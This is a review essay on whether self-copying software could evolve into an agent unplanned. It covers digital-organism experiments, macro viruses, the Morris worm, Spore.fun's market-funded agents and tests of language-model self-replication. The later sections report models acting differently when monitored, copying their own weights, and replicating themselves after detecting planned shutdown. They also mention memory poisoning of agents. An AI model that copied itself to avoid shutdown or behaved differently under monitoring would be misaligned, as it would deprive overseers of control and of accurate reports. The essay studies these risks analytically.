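# Minimal capacities for agency in evolving software: telling self from non-self, responding to threats, and cooperating

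## What would it mean for software to become an agent unplanned?

Evolving software consists of programs that multiply by copying, with small inherited differences that lead some variants to leave more copies than others. Researchers have run such programs since around 1990, mostly to study evolution. More recently, some have asked whether such software could become an agent unplanned, meaning without any designer or user setting out to produce one, and whether this could happen long before the software came near human intelligence. Agency here means a system's capacity to act on its surroundings in ways organised by its own goals or norms. Three modest capacities look like plausible early steps towards unplanned agency: telling self from non-self, responding to threats, and cooperating.

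### Natural selection in a computer's memory

A program of 80 instructions could do nothing but copy itself into free memory and start the copy running. The copy would then do the same. If the machine occasionally writes a wrong instruction, most of these mistakes will ruin the copy and many others will make no difference, but very rarely one will produce a program that does the same job in 70 instructions. If each instruction takes one tick and all the programs run at the same time, the original line doubles every 80 ticks and the shorter one every 70. After 5,600 ticks, the original has doubled 70 times and the shorter one 80 times, so the shorter one has gained on the original by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand. Real memory would fill up long before then. Once it was full, each new copy would have to overwrite an old one, and the slower line would start to shrink in number.

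Natural selection requires replication, variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success, and the example has all four. Programs make copies, the copies sometimes differ, copies of the short program are also short, and short programs leave more copies. If an operator restored every new copy to the original text, there would be no heredity, and the advantage of being short would be lost each generation. If all variants copied equally fast, their proportions would still change, but only by chance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), written for general readers, notes that evolution doesn't require DNA, cells or biological life. It also doesn't require anyone to intend the result.

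A digital organism is a self-copying program that mutates and competes inside a simulated computer. Thomas Ray built Tierra, the first platform on which such programs evolved in complex ways. He designed its instruction language so that a program often still works after a random change. All programs in Tierra share one memory, so one program can run or disrupt another's code. Chris Adami, Titus Brown and Charles Ofria modelled Avida on Tierra but gave each program its own address space, which other programs could not access. This made experiments easier to interpret, and evolutionary biologists such as Richard Lenski used Avida to test hypotheses about evolution.

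### Breeders and ecosystems

Much depends on what determines which copies multiply. *Evolvable AI* (2026; abstract reprinted in The Living Library, an online digest of governance research), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes two scenarios for AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, as when an engineer generates a hundred variants of a prompt, scores them on a test and keeps the best five. In an ecosystem scenario, an open environment selects the variants and human control of reproduction weakens, as it would if programs spread from machine to machine simply because they were good at spreading. The three argue that selfish replication under those conditions reliably leads to cheating, parasitism,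 deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

Tierra doesn't fit neatly into either scenario. Nobody scores the programs, so selection works as it does in an ecosystem, but the researcher owns the machine and can switch it off. A real deployment could combine these features differently, because how programs are selected and who can stop them are separate questions.

Breeding is also less safe than it sounds. A breeder judges by what a system does in tests, and as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out, tests of that sort can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. (The reply answers a critic who thinks that they overstate how close the danger is.)

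How would anyone notice that an AI system had acquired the ingredients of evolution? Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose looking for five properties:

- the system can start new instances of itself;
- prompts, memories, tools, code or fine-tuned additions persist from one instance to the next;
- something alters them, for example rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
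- rewards, benchmarks, market success or the evasion of controls favour some variants over others;
- the system has access to an environment, through a browser, say, or rented computing power.

All but the last restate the four conditions for natural selection in engineering terms. Heredity works differently in software, though. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, whereas organisms must wait for useful mutations. That would make evolution faster, but it would also make it harder to tell whether selection produced any given improvement.

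### Three ways of deciding what counts as an agent

None of this is enough to make a program an agent. A virus that copies well has evolved, but few people would say that it acts. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that a system must have individuality, asymmetry of interaction, and normativity to be an agent, and that having all three is sufficient.

Individuality means that the system's own activity separates it from its surroundings. A cell makes the membrane that encloses it, whereas a clock has a boundary only because people who want to tell the time count certain parts as the clock. More exactly, the individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, keeps at least one other going, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Whatever affects the network without depending on it belongs to the environment.

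Asymmetry of interaction means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues tried to cash this out as supplying the energy, and then as statistical influence, and found counterexamples to both. A gliding bird lets the wind do the work. Someone diving off a cliff follows nearly the same path as someone falling off it. They settled on a weaker idea, which they write like this:

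```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S)      (p is part of Q)
```

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two lines are symmetrical. The third adds that the system itself changes some of those conditions, p, during a period T. The diver's legs change the condition from standing on rock to free fall, after which gravity can produce the rest of the dive.

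Normativity means that the interaction can go well or badly by a standard that comes from the system itself. A tremor in Parkinson's disease starts in the person's own body, but it isn't governed by a norm, so it is not an action. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what its body needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all the conditions because it builds itself, it drives its own swimming, and the swimming helps keep it alive. Some outcomes are bad for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching, because they end the process that it consists of.

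Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that adjusts its dealings with its environment in ways that help to sustain it. The organisation need not be alive, they add, which allows for software agents. But their definition excludes any system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside, which matters a good deal for AI. They concede that the account is unfinished. Whether something is a "condition" or just another variable is often the modeller's choice. They also leave open how to treat a reflex that works independently of the rest of the organism.

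Functional definitions of agency do not require a system's norms to come from within. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) say a system has functional agency if it generates actions directed at an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. Each element can vary in degree. For example, a model of outcomes may represent only correlations, the effects of interventions, or counterfactuals about what would have happened otherwise. The objective may come from anywhere. Miehling and colleagues specify that they mean autonomy in choosing means, and they treat autonomy in choosing ends as a separate, stronger condition.

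That change can reverse the conclusion about whether a system is an agent. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) adopts normativity from the 2009 account but interprets it as behaviour guided by specific goals, including goals that users supply. It leaves individuality out of its list of conditions. Under that interpretation, large language models meet every condition on the list more fully than earlier kinds of AI do. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses the original interpretation and concludes that ChatGPT is not an agent. The disagreement comes mostly from whose goals count, and little of it comes from facts about the models.

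Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, whether something counts as an agent depends on how an observer explains its behaviour. The observer can appeal to its physical make-up, to what it was designed for, or to the beliefs and desires that would make sense of what it does. Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, summarises these options and notes the common complaint that the third relies on folk psychology. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, develops Dennett's idea by treating agency as a way of compressing a description, adopted when it predicts well. His example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists model it with feedback equations, developmental biologists treat it as pursuing goals, and cognitive scientists would probably deny it agency because it has no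 memory or representation of a goal. Hallgren thinks that each model captures something and that none is simply wrong.

Here is how four cases come out.

| | Minimal agency | Functional agency | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. It does not produce itself, and its target temperature comes from outside. | None. It reacts, with no model of outcomes and no adaptation. | Adds little to a description of the design. |
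| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes, on all three conditions. | Low. Whether it represents outcomes at all is doubtful. | Some biologists find it useful; cognitive scientists tend to resist it. |
| Simple digital organism | Doubtful. It copies itself but hardly maintains itself. | Low. It acts, but adjusts mainly over generations. | Handy for guessing which variants will spread. |
| Chatbot | No. It fails individuality and normativity, and partly asymmetry. | Middling. It tracks context and holds correlations between prompts and replies. | Very useful for predicting replies. |

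Barandiaran and colleagues graded the bacterium, Miehling and colleagues graded the thermostat and the language model, and Barandiaran and Almendros graded the chatbot on the 2009 conditions. The other entries apply the same tests to cases they did not grade, of which the digital organism is the least settled. A cell that stops working falls apart, but a digital organism's code stays in memory without decaying, so it has little upkeep to do. Its activity sustains its line of descent rather than the individual program. Similarly, a population may adapt by coming to copy faster even though no single program in it ever changes what it does. A digital organism that repaired its own damaged code, and changed its behaviour to keep repairing it, would be a much better candidate for agency, though some philosophers object that no algorithm could qualify even then.

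The chatbot has the opposite profile. Nearly everyone finds it natural to explain its replies by what it "wants" to say. But Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a language model is not produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it, and they prefer to call it a library that talks. A language-model agent, which has tools and memory and can carry out many steps towards a task, does better on the functional scale because it can intervene and see what happens. This does not give it goals of its own. Chai and Railton (2025), in the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (updated July 2026), observe that humans still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, which have latitude mainly over sub-goals and plans.

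The 2009 account addresses the right question for unplanned agency, which is where the norms come from, and the functional account describes how much a system can do about them. The intentional stance is best kept as a warning, because people will find it useful to describe many programs as agents even though nothing is at stake for those programs.

### Agency without much intelligence, and without settling consciousness

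An agent can have very little intelligence. Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva cannot plan and has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They see little reason not to call it an agent, as long as we remember how limited its profile is. Conversely, a program that predicts protein structures does something intelligent but takes no action. Ferreira (2026) draws a similar distinction in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, which argues that a model may reason fluently without holding any lasting commitments.

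Agency and intelligence reinforce each other. Chai and Railton argue that acting exposes a system to feedback it can learn from, and that early organisms with weak agency could give rise to more capable ones this way. If they are right, weak agency comes before high intelligence, so waiting for signs of high intelligence would be a poor way to detect weak agency.

One can ask whether a program acts under norms of its own without knowing whether it feels anything. Naidoo considers consciousness an unhelpful test of agency because too much about it remains unresolved, and none of the three definitions above mentions experience. Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, holds that cognition and consciousness evolved along separate lines and that greater cleverness alone will not make AI conscious. But he thinks artificial consciousness would require a self-maintaining system that settles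 competing demands under real constraint, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent. The questions of agency and consciousness may therefore overlap at that point.

### Three routes, and what counts as evidence for each

The eighty-instruction program illustrates the route of selection among copies. Variants whose behaviour happens to protect or multiply their line become common, and after enough generations the population is full of programs that act as though copying mattered to them. This can happen without anyone intending it or any program representing copying as a goal. Whether copying ever becomes a norm of the program's own depends on how far its behaviour also keeps the program itself going.

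Agency might also be a by-product of training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, until its outputs score well, and this can also instil habits that nobody asked for. Miehling and colleagues cite experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude behaved differently when monitored, and others in which models attempted to copy their own weights. These experiments took place in controlled settings, and they show unwanted behaviour in pursuit of some objective, which falls well short of showing that a model generates its own norms.

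A third possibility is interaction among many simple programs. Miehling and colleagues argue that a collection of language models, tools, people and surroundings can have more agency than any of its parts, because feedback between the parts produces behavior that no part produces alone. An ant colony is the familiar comparison. Their position paper argues for mechanisms but doesn't demonstrate a case.

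The routes can combine. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. But once a trained model can copy itself with heritable changes, selection can act on the copies.

Self-protective or cooperative acts by a language model are therefore weak evidence of how evolved software would behave. People guard themselves, recognise their own work, make alliances and bear grudges, and they have written extensively about all of it. A model that learns to continue human text will learn those patterns too, whether or not they would help a program leave more copies of itself. A chatbot is about equally likely to plead against being switched off whether or not selection favours self-protection in software, so the plea is little evidence either way. *Instrumental succession* argues that much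 speculation about AI wrongly assumes it will behave as organisms do, even though natural selection shaped human goals to serve reproduction, while AI has been engineered.

Selection could also remove capacities that training produced. Generating fluent protest takes computation, and in a population that competes for memory, a terse variant that copies itself to a second machine might replace a fluent one within a few generations. Good evidence about selection, unlike a transcript, would start from a population with little or none of the capacity, show the capacity spreading through inherited variation, and then show that variants without it leave fewer copies. Digital organisms make this experiment possible. Trained capacities still matter to the risk because they set the starting point for any later evolution, but they are little help in predicting its direction.

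### What the three capacities might contribute

Self-nonself discrimination means treating one's own parts, copies or products differently from everything else, with or without awareness. The hypothesis is that this supports individuality. A program that can recognize its own code can repair it, refuse to run foreign code, and direct benefits to its copies. But on the 2009 account, an individual exists because its processes sustain one another, so recognition might only label an existing boundary. The hypothesis would be wrong if programs became well-bounded individuals just as readily without self-recognition.

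Threat response is a change in behaviour, triggered by signs of danger, that makes damage or deletion less likely. It comes closest to what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by regulation, since the system changes how it interacts with its environment and persists as a result. The hypothesis here is that threat response contributes both asymmetry and the beginnings of normativity. A fixed alarm installed by a programmer would not be enough, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether a single evolved reflex would be. A response that varied with the program's own condition would be stronger support.

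Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. It could make an agent larger and more complex. Programs that come to need each other's products begin to resemble the network of mutually sustaining processes in the definition. If they end up reproducing only together, they have gone through a transition in individuality, in which once-independent replicators become parts of one new reproducing individual. Most cooperation stops well short of that, and helping each other does not by itself make programs a single individual. The question to test is whether cooperation among programs ever produces a whole that protects and reproduces itself as a unit, and whether this can happen without people arranging it.

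## Has software ever begun to evolve on its own?

Software has begun to evolve on its own in simulated computers, where random bytes have given rise to programs that copy themselves and compete, without anyone writing the first copier. On real machines, computer viruses of the 1990s sometimes turned into new, working viruses by accident, and more recently agents built on language models have copied themselves in tests and multiplied on a cryptocurrency market. But in each of these real-machine cases, at least one condition for natural selection is weak, absent or supplied by people.

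### Self-copying programs from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both began with a self-copying program that a person had written, so neither shows whether one would arise unaided. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one, filling a simulated "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their programming language, BFF, has only ten instructions, which move two heads along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing when executed, though a zero can end a loop. Instructions and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself.

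One round, or epoch, goes like this:

1. Pair the programs at random, in random order.
2. Join each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
3. Run the string from the beginning until it halts or reaches a fixed limit.
4. Cut it in half and return both halves to the soup in their altered state.

Nobody scores the programs, and the number of programs never changes. In the standard version, random mutations also alter bytes at a low rate (0.024%). At first, most pairings achieve little. But if the first half of a string happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes into the second half, the loop overwrites its partner, and two copies go back into the soup instead of one. Each copy can then do the same to its next partner. One copier that the team extracted copied itself backwards, which still produced an exact copy because it was a palindrome.

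A soup full of copies compresses much better than a soup of random bytes, so the team used compressibility to detect takeovers automatically. They ran each of the following versions 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which copiers took over |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 epochs, with mutation | about 40% |
| Random start, 16,000 epochs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | about 50% |
| Random start, only 128 epochs | 0.3% |
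| One hand-written copier added, 128 epochs | 22% |

The two short versions test whether a copier was simply there from the start, by luck. A copier that someone inserts takes over only about a fifth of the time, because its partners or a mutation often destroy it first. If copiers took over 0.3% of the short unseeded runs, then perhaps one run in seventy began with a copier, far too few to account for the 40%. More surprisingly, copiers took over at least as often without mutation, when programs changed only by overwriting themselves and one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly through this self-modification.

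They also tracked one run by tagging every byte with its origin. The first copier appeared around epoch 2,355, but it could not handle zeros. Zeros then spread through the soup and a different family of copiers took over, so selection had begun to act on programs that nobody had written.

### Finding a copier and spreading it are different problems

Some of the same Google team later revised part of this account in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 experiments could only detect copiers that had already taken over, so the team built a test for single programs. It runs a program against random partners for five generations, in several parallel trials, and counts it as a copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved. This let them ask how many programs each method must go through, on average, before the first copier appears.

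| How new programs arise | Programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs and overwrite each other | 5 million |
| Fresh random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |
| Gradual mutation, 1 byte in 100, all values equally likely | 440 million |
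| Gradual mutation, 1 byte in 100, using the recipe with the value 64 | 990,000 |

Interaction is a fairly ordinary way of searching. Random sampling easily beats it when the mix of bytes is right, but the best mixes depend on a good deal of human knowledge. For example, the value 64 helps because it places the two heads exactly one program apart, which a person had to notice. Mutation without such help did far worse than interaction. Soups without mutation do produce copiers, as the 2024 control showed, but this no longer suggests that interaction has special creative power.

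A copier cannot spread, however it arose, unless it interacts with other programs. When Knierim and colleagues limited how copied fragments could combine into longer ones, copiers still appeared, though somewhat more slowly, but they no longer took over the soup. For software in general, the question is therefore both how common copiers are among the programs that could arise and whether the environment lets a copier write itself into places occupied by other programs.

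How easily a copier arises by chance depends heavily on the language. One copier in 29 million random strings is about as rare as a string with three particular bytes exactly right. In a variant of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, is at the other extreme. The shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. None arose by itself in billions of executions, although a copier they inserted by hand often took over quickly. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string would match about once in 10^60 tries. Some bytes in a real copier can vary, so the true odds are better, but evidently still far too low.

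Real processors fall in between. The team emulated the Z80, an 8-bit chip, with programs of 16 bytes laid out on a grid. Copiers that used the chip's stack appeared, several kinds coexisted for a while, and then copiers that used its block-copy instructions displaced them. So a practical instruction set can support the whole process. But those programs were tiny, and any of them could overwrite its neighbours, which modern operating systems are designed to prevent.

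### Computer viruses that only changed their looks

Computer viruses get around those protections and already copy themselves, so they seem the most likely place to find evolution outside the laboratory. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) looked for it there in *Darwin Inside the Machines*. More than 700,000 new malicious programs appeared in 2007 alone, and as far as the researchers could tell, people had engineered all of them. Many viruses scrambled their own code at every copy to avoid recognition, but each copy still did exactly what its ancestor did.

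The three call this cryptic variation, and argue that it cannot lead to further evolution. If all variants behave alike, none copies itself better than the others, and a defence aimed at the behaviour eliminates them all. That seems slightly too strong given their own examples. Chance corruption once altered an inessential part of a virus called CIH. The altered copy still replicated, and most scanners missed it, which is an advantage for a virus even if its function is unchanged. But this is far from a virus gaining a new ability through a series of selected mutations. They knew of no such case, only of failed attempts to build one. Their data stop in about 2008.

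Lack of time does not explain why software has not begun to evolve on its own. A laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and a computer virus could go through that many in weeks.

### Why ordinary code evolves badly

Part of the explanation is a limit on how much error a line of copies can stand. Suppose that one type of program leaves *s* copies for every copy that its competitors leave. It is *L* instructions long, and copying garbles each instruction with probability *u*. A copy then comes out perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. The type persists only if its advantage makes up for the copies it loses to errors:

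```
s(1 - u)^L > 1
```

Biologists call this limit the error threshold. If *u* = 0.005, or one error per 200 instructions, about 67% of copies of an 80-instruction program like the copier in the earlier example are perfect. Its *s* then has to be above roughly 1.5, which is a large but conceivable advantage. For a program of 10,000 instructions, the chance of a perfect copy is about 2 in 10^22, and *s* would have to exceed 10^21, an advantage no program will ever have over its rivals. With a twofold advantage, the longest program that could persist at this error rate has about 138 instructions. A 10,000-instruction program with the same advantage could persist only if copying made fewer than one error in about 14,000 instructions.

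Ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly, well within the threshold. A word processor doesn't evolve because such accurate copying produces almost no variation. Raising the error rate produces more variation but soon pushes a long program over the threshold.

A middle path exists if many errors are harmless, but in ordinary machine code few are. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that the x86 instruction set, which most personal computers used, tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of the code. In languages designed for artificial life, several to tens of percent of mutations leave a working program. Ideally, they say, 10% to 40% of mutations should be neutral. Neutral mutations matter because a useful new function often requires several changes. A lineage that can accumulate harmless changes may end up one mutation away from an improvement, instead of needing all the changes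 at once.

The simple formula is too pessimistic for code that tolerates some errors, because it counts every error as fatal. If a fraction *f* of errors is harmless, *u*(1 − *f*) replaces *u*. A program of 10,000 instructions in which 99% of errors are harmless is then about as fragile as one of 100 instructions, and *s* need only exceed about 1.65. Short programs are also less likely to mutate. If the 0.024% mutation rate in the soup experiments is a chance per byte in each epoch, a full 64-byte program gets through an epoch unmutated more than 98% of the time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that their copiers, most of which can be very small, remained far from the limit.

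### Word viruses that changed by accident

The macro viruses of the 1990s tolerated corruption of their code better than machine-code viruses did. A macro is a small program in the scripting language of an application such as Microsoft Word, and it travels inside documents. Dave Chess's *Mushy Mutating Macros* compares machine code to an eggshell, which resists a small push and then cracks, and macros to clay, which takes a new shape. Macros contain comments and other text with no function, and many macro viruses carried several copies of their spreading code. Corruption had created virtually all of the more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD. NPAD could survive corruption because about half of its 100 lines rarely ran and had nothing to do with spreading.

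The anti-virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, adds another reason. Virus writers often included an instruction to carry on after an error, so Word skipped the garbled lines and ran the rest. He counts a set of macros as a virus only if its copies can go on making copies. By that standard, several kinds of accident produced new viruses:

- Rapi had a bug that left some of its macros behind when a user saved a document in the ordinary way. The smaller set still spread, soon lost more macros, and then stabilised in a third form.
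- Dzt consisted of two macros. On machines that also carried an older virus, some anti-virus programs mistook one for the other and removed only half of Dzt. The remaining half spread by itself, so the cleaning tool had created a new virus.
- Cebu copied every macro it found in a document, including macros that belonged to the user. One customer tried to get rid of it with Microsoft's own anti-virus tool, which consisted of macros too, and the virus then carried the tool into all his documents.

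These changes passed from copy to copy, and most were unplanned. Cebu acquired whole pieces of working code in one step, as bacteria do when they take up each other's genes. The macro viruses are therefore a good example of unplanned evolution in the wild for three of the four conditions.

Selection is harder to establish. Broken variants died out. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), which reprints an article from 1999, mentions reduced viruses that no longer replicated. But anti-virus researchers collected variants to recognise them, and did not measure which ones spread faster. Rapi's reduced forms kept turning up because the same bug kept producing them, which would happen even if they spread no better than the original. Chess describes how selection could work. If a virus gave itself away by displaying a silly message every March, and a harmless macro happened to overwrite the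 message, the silent version would outlast the original. The example is convincing, but he made it up, and he expected deliberately written viruses to remain the greater problem.

### Spore.fun, where agents bred on a market

In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a service that rents out computing power, launched Spore.fun, an experiment that put its agents on the open internet. Tierra and Avida had run in closed worlds, and some researchers think this is why they stopped producing much novelty after a while. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed Spore.fun for four months through the agents' posts, their financial transactions and two interviews with developers.

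Each language-model agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. It runs in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. When created, it issues a token, a small speculative currency, and then promotes it with jokes and replies. The proceeds pay for its computing. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. An agent that doesn't reach that value within a set time, such as two weeks, deletes itself.

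The offspring inherit a file of settings, such as how often to post, how to word prompts and when to put money into the market. Reproduction copies the file, changes some of the values at random and starts a new agent with its own wallet. Hu and Rong describe this genome as containing only behavioural settings, so the language model, which does most of the agents' work, doesn't evolve. The founder had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 only the founder was still running.

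Phala advertises these agents as evolving "without human intervention". That is true of the moment of reproduction, which software handles. Almost everything else involved people:

- People wrote the rules of life and death, including the $500,000 threshold.
- Traders, some of them using bots, decided which tokens rose. One developer recalled a market so hot that money poured into Adam and Eve almost as soon as their tokens existed.
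- When "snipers" began buying up new tokens the instant they appeared, the project changed the way agents launched them, and later changed it again.

Hu and Rong describe the struggle with the snipers as a co-evolutionary arms race. The agents' side looks more like engineering, because the new defences were patches to the launch procedure rather than chance mutations that spread.

The experiment also provides little evidence about selection. There were only thirteen descendants over four generations, and market sentiment changed while they lived. An agent may have reached the threshold because of its inherited settings, or because it was born in a good week. Distinguishing these explanations would require showing that some settings reliably did better, and that the offspring of successful agents did better than others born at the same time. The founder outlived all its descendants, which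 does not suggest that the line was improving. Hu and Rong say that the run was short and did not achieve open-ended evolution.

Spore.fun shows that software can pay for its own reproduction, at least while people are willing to buy the tokens it issues. It also has features of both breeding and an ecosystem, since humans set the criterion for success and many strangers with their own motives then determined which agents met it.

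### Language models that copy themselves when asked

An agent on Spore.fun reproduces by calling a routine that its developers wrote. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether language-model agents could work out how to copy themselves. They tested 32 systems, each combining a language model with the same software for planning and running commands. They asked each system to replicate itself, gave no detailed instructions, and repeated the test ten times. A trial succeeded if a separate copy, including the model, was running and responding to messages at the end.

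Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. These rates are rough, because one success in ten trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

"No human intervention" means that nobody intervened after a person had set the task. The test took place in an isolated environment, on a machine the system could reach. Pan and colleagues mainly chose models whose weights anyone can download, because a copy that relies on a company's server would stop working if the company switched the server off. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported much less ability in their own models, but they had tested separate sub-tasks with different supporting software, so the results are not directly comparable.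 The models Pan and colleagues used came out between May 2024 and January 2025, and newer ones would probably succeed more often.

In another scenario, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down. Pan and colleagues report cases in which it copied itself without being told to. They had designed the scenario to test whether this could happen, and they interpret the copying as a means to the system's long-term goal. Copying for that reason differs from copying that has become common in a lineage because copiers leave more copies.

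The tests cover only the first condition for evolution, and success requires only one working copy. Bontchev would not have called a macro set a virus on that basis, because its copies must also be able to copy themselves. The task doesn't require variation either. Faithful copies of a model's weights are identical, so even after many generations there would be no differences for selection to act on.

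### Agents that rewrite themselves

Variation could come from agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools as they work, with the changes persisting into later sessions. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) see agents with persistent memory as a way to take artificial life out of closed worlds designed by researchers.

A single agent that rewrites its notes is learning rather than evolving, because each version replaces the last and none leaves more descendants than another. An operator can introduce competition by running twenty copies, letting their notes diverge and cloning the most successful one, but the operator is then acting as a breeder.

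Self-modification also lets outsiders change what an agent retains. The Spore.fun agents stored every mention and reply they received on X, and these influenced what they later wrote. The developers had hoped this would produce novelty, but it also exposed the agents to memory poisoning, in which outsiders plant messages to change how an agent behaves. These changes can last as long as any mutation, but an opponent may have designed them, so persistence alone is weak evidence that a change will help an agent survive.

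The table below scores each case on the conditions for natural selection, with the human contribution in the last column.

| Case | Replication | Variation | Heredity | Differences in success due to inherited traits | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-byte soups | Yes, once a copier arises | Yes, even without mutation | Yes | Yes; one family of copiers displaces another | The language and the rules for pairing |
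| Machine-code viruses, to about 2008 | Yes | Mostly in appearance | Yes for function; disguises change with each copy | Rare; a corrupted CIH escaped most scanners | The viruses, their disguises and the defences |
| Word macro viruses | Yes | Yes, often by accident | Yes | Broken variants die out; otherwise unmeasured | The original viruses, shared documents and faulty clean-ups |
| Spore.fun | Yes, 13 descendants | Yes, random changes to settings | Yes, for settings | Possible, but luck and market mood could explain the results | The threshold, the money and the patches |
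| Self-copying tests | Yes, one generation required | None required | Yes, if the copy is faithful | No; the copies do not compete | The task, the software and the test machine |
| Agents that rewrite their own memory or prompts | Only if someone or something copies them | Yes | Yes, between sessions and into any copies that include the changes | Only if versions multiply at different rates | Usually the goal, and any choice between versions |

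## How can a program tell itself from what is not itself?

A program can tell itself from other things with very little machinery. A recognisable string of bytes and a routine that looks for it may be enough. It is harder to say what such a program has recognised, because "itself" can mean five different things:

- its parts, as when a program compares its own code with a stored checksum before running it;
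- its boundary, or the line between what it controls and what merely happens around it;
- its copies, as when a program checks whether another instance is already running on the same machine;
- its lineage, which includes relatives that have mutated and are no longer exact copies;
- its output, such as a file it wrote or a paragraph it generated.

A program can have one of these abilities without another. The macro virus Cebu treated users' macros as its own parts and carried them into new documents, yet it still made working copies of itself. Recognising exact copies is also much easier than recognising a lineage. With one copying error per 200 instructions, fewer than 2% of the 80-instruction program's descendants still match it exactly after ten generations, even if no mutation is harmful. A program that accepted only exact copies would treat almost all of those descendants as foreign.

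A program might find its boundary by learning what it controls, without inspecting any code. *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (Lippi, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that observes a set of variables, including its own internal state, and chooses from a set of actions, including doing nothing. It tries the actions and learns which variables each one changes. Changes that do not depend on its actions must have another cause. In a small test by the same group, devices in a two-room smart home learned this way how to make a room dark. A boundary based on control is not always the one we would want, since it includes a reliable tool that belongs to someone else, and would include a second copy of the program that happened to act in step with the first.

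### A tag, and the worm of 1988

The simplest way for a program to recognise its copies is a tag, a mark that every copy carries and looks for in others. The program doesn't need a model of itself to use one. Evolution could plausibly produce a tag, since any stretch of code that all the copies share will work as one.

The Morris worm relied on a check of this kind. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that broke into Unix machines over the internet, copied itself onto them and attacked further machines from there. The network then had about 60,000 computers (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989, *With Microscope and Tweezers*), and the worm reached thousands of them (Spafford, *The Internet Worm*). Much of the damage came from overload, which *A Tour of the Worm* attributes to the many worms running at once. It also describes machines that slowed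 down again within minutes of a restart.

Morris had tried to keep the worm from repeatedly infecting the same machine. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, the worm queried each machine for an existing copy and normally did not copy itself there if the answer was yes. Administrators could have protected their machines by making them falsely answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway at every seventh yes. He underestimated how often machines would receive the query.

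Once every machine has a copy, all further attempts are on machines that already have one, but one in seven still adds another. The new copies make attempts too, so if none of them ever stops, the total doubles for roughly every five attempts that each copy makes. The check slowed the growth, but it was still exponential.

Morris's dilemma applies to tags in general. Anyone who can forge a tag can control a program that always trusts it, but a program that sometimes ignores the tag loses some of the benefit. A secret key would be harder to forge, but every genuine copy has to carry it, so anyone who captures one copy may be able to read the key. In Tierra's shared memory, a rival could copy a neighbour's tag as easily as any other code, but this would be much harder in Avida.

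### Detectors for everything else

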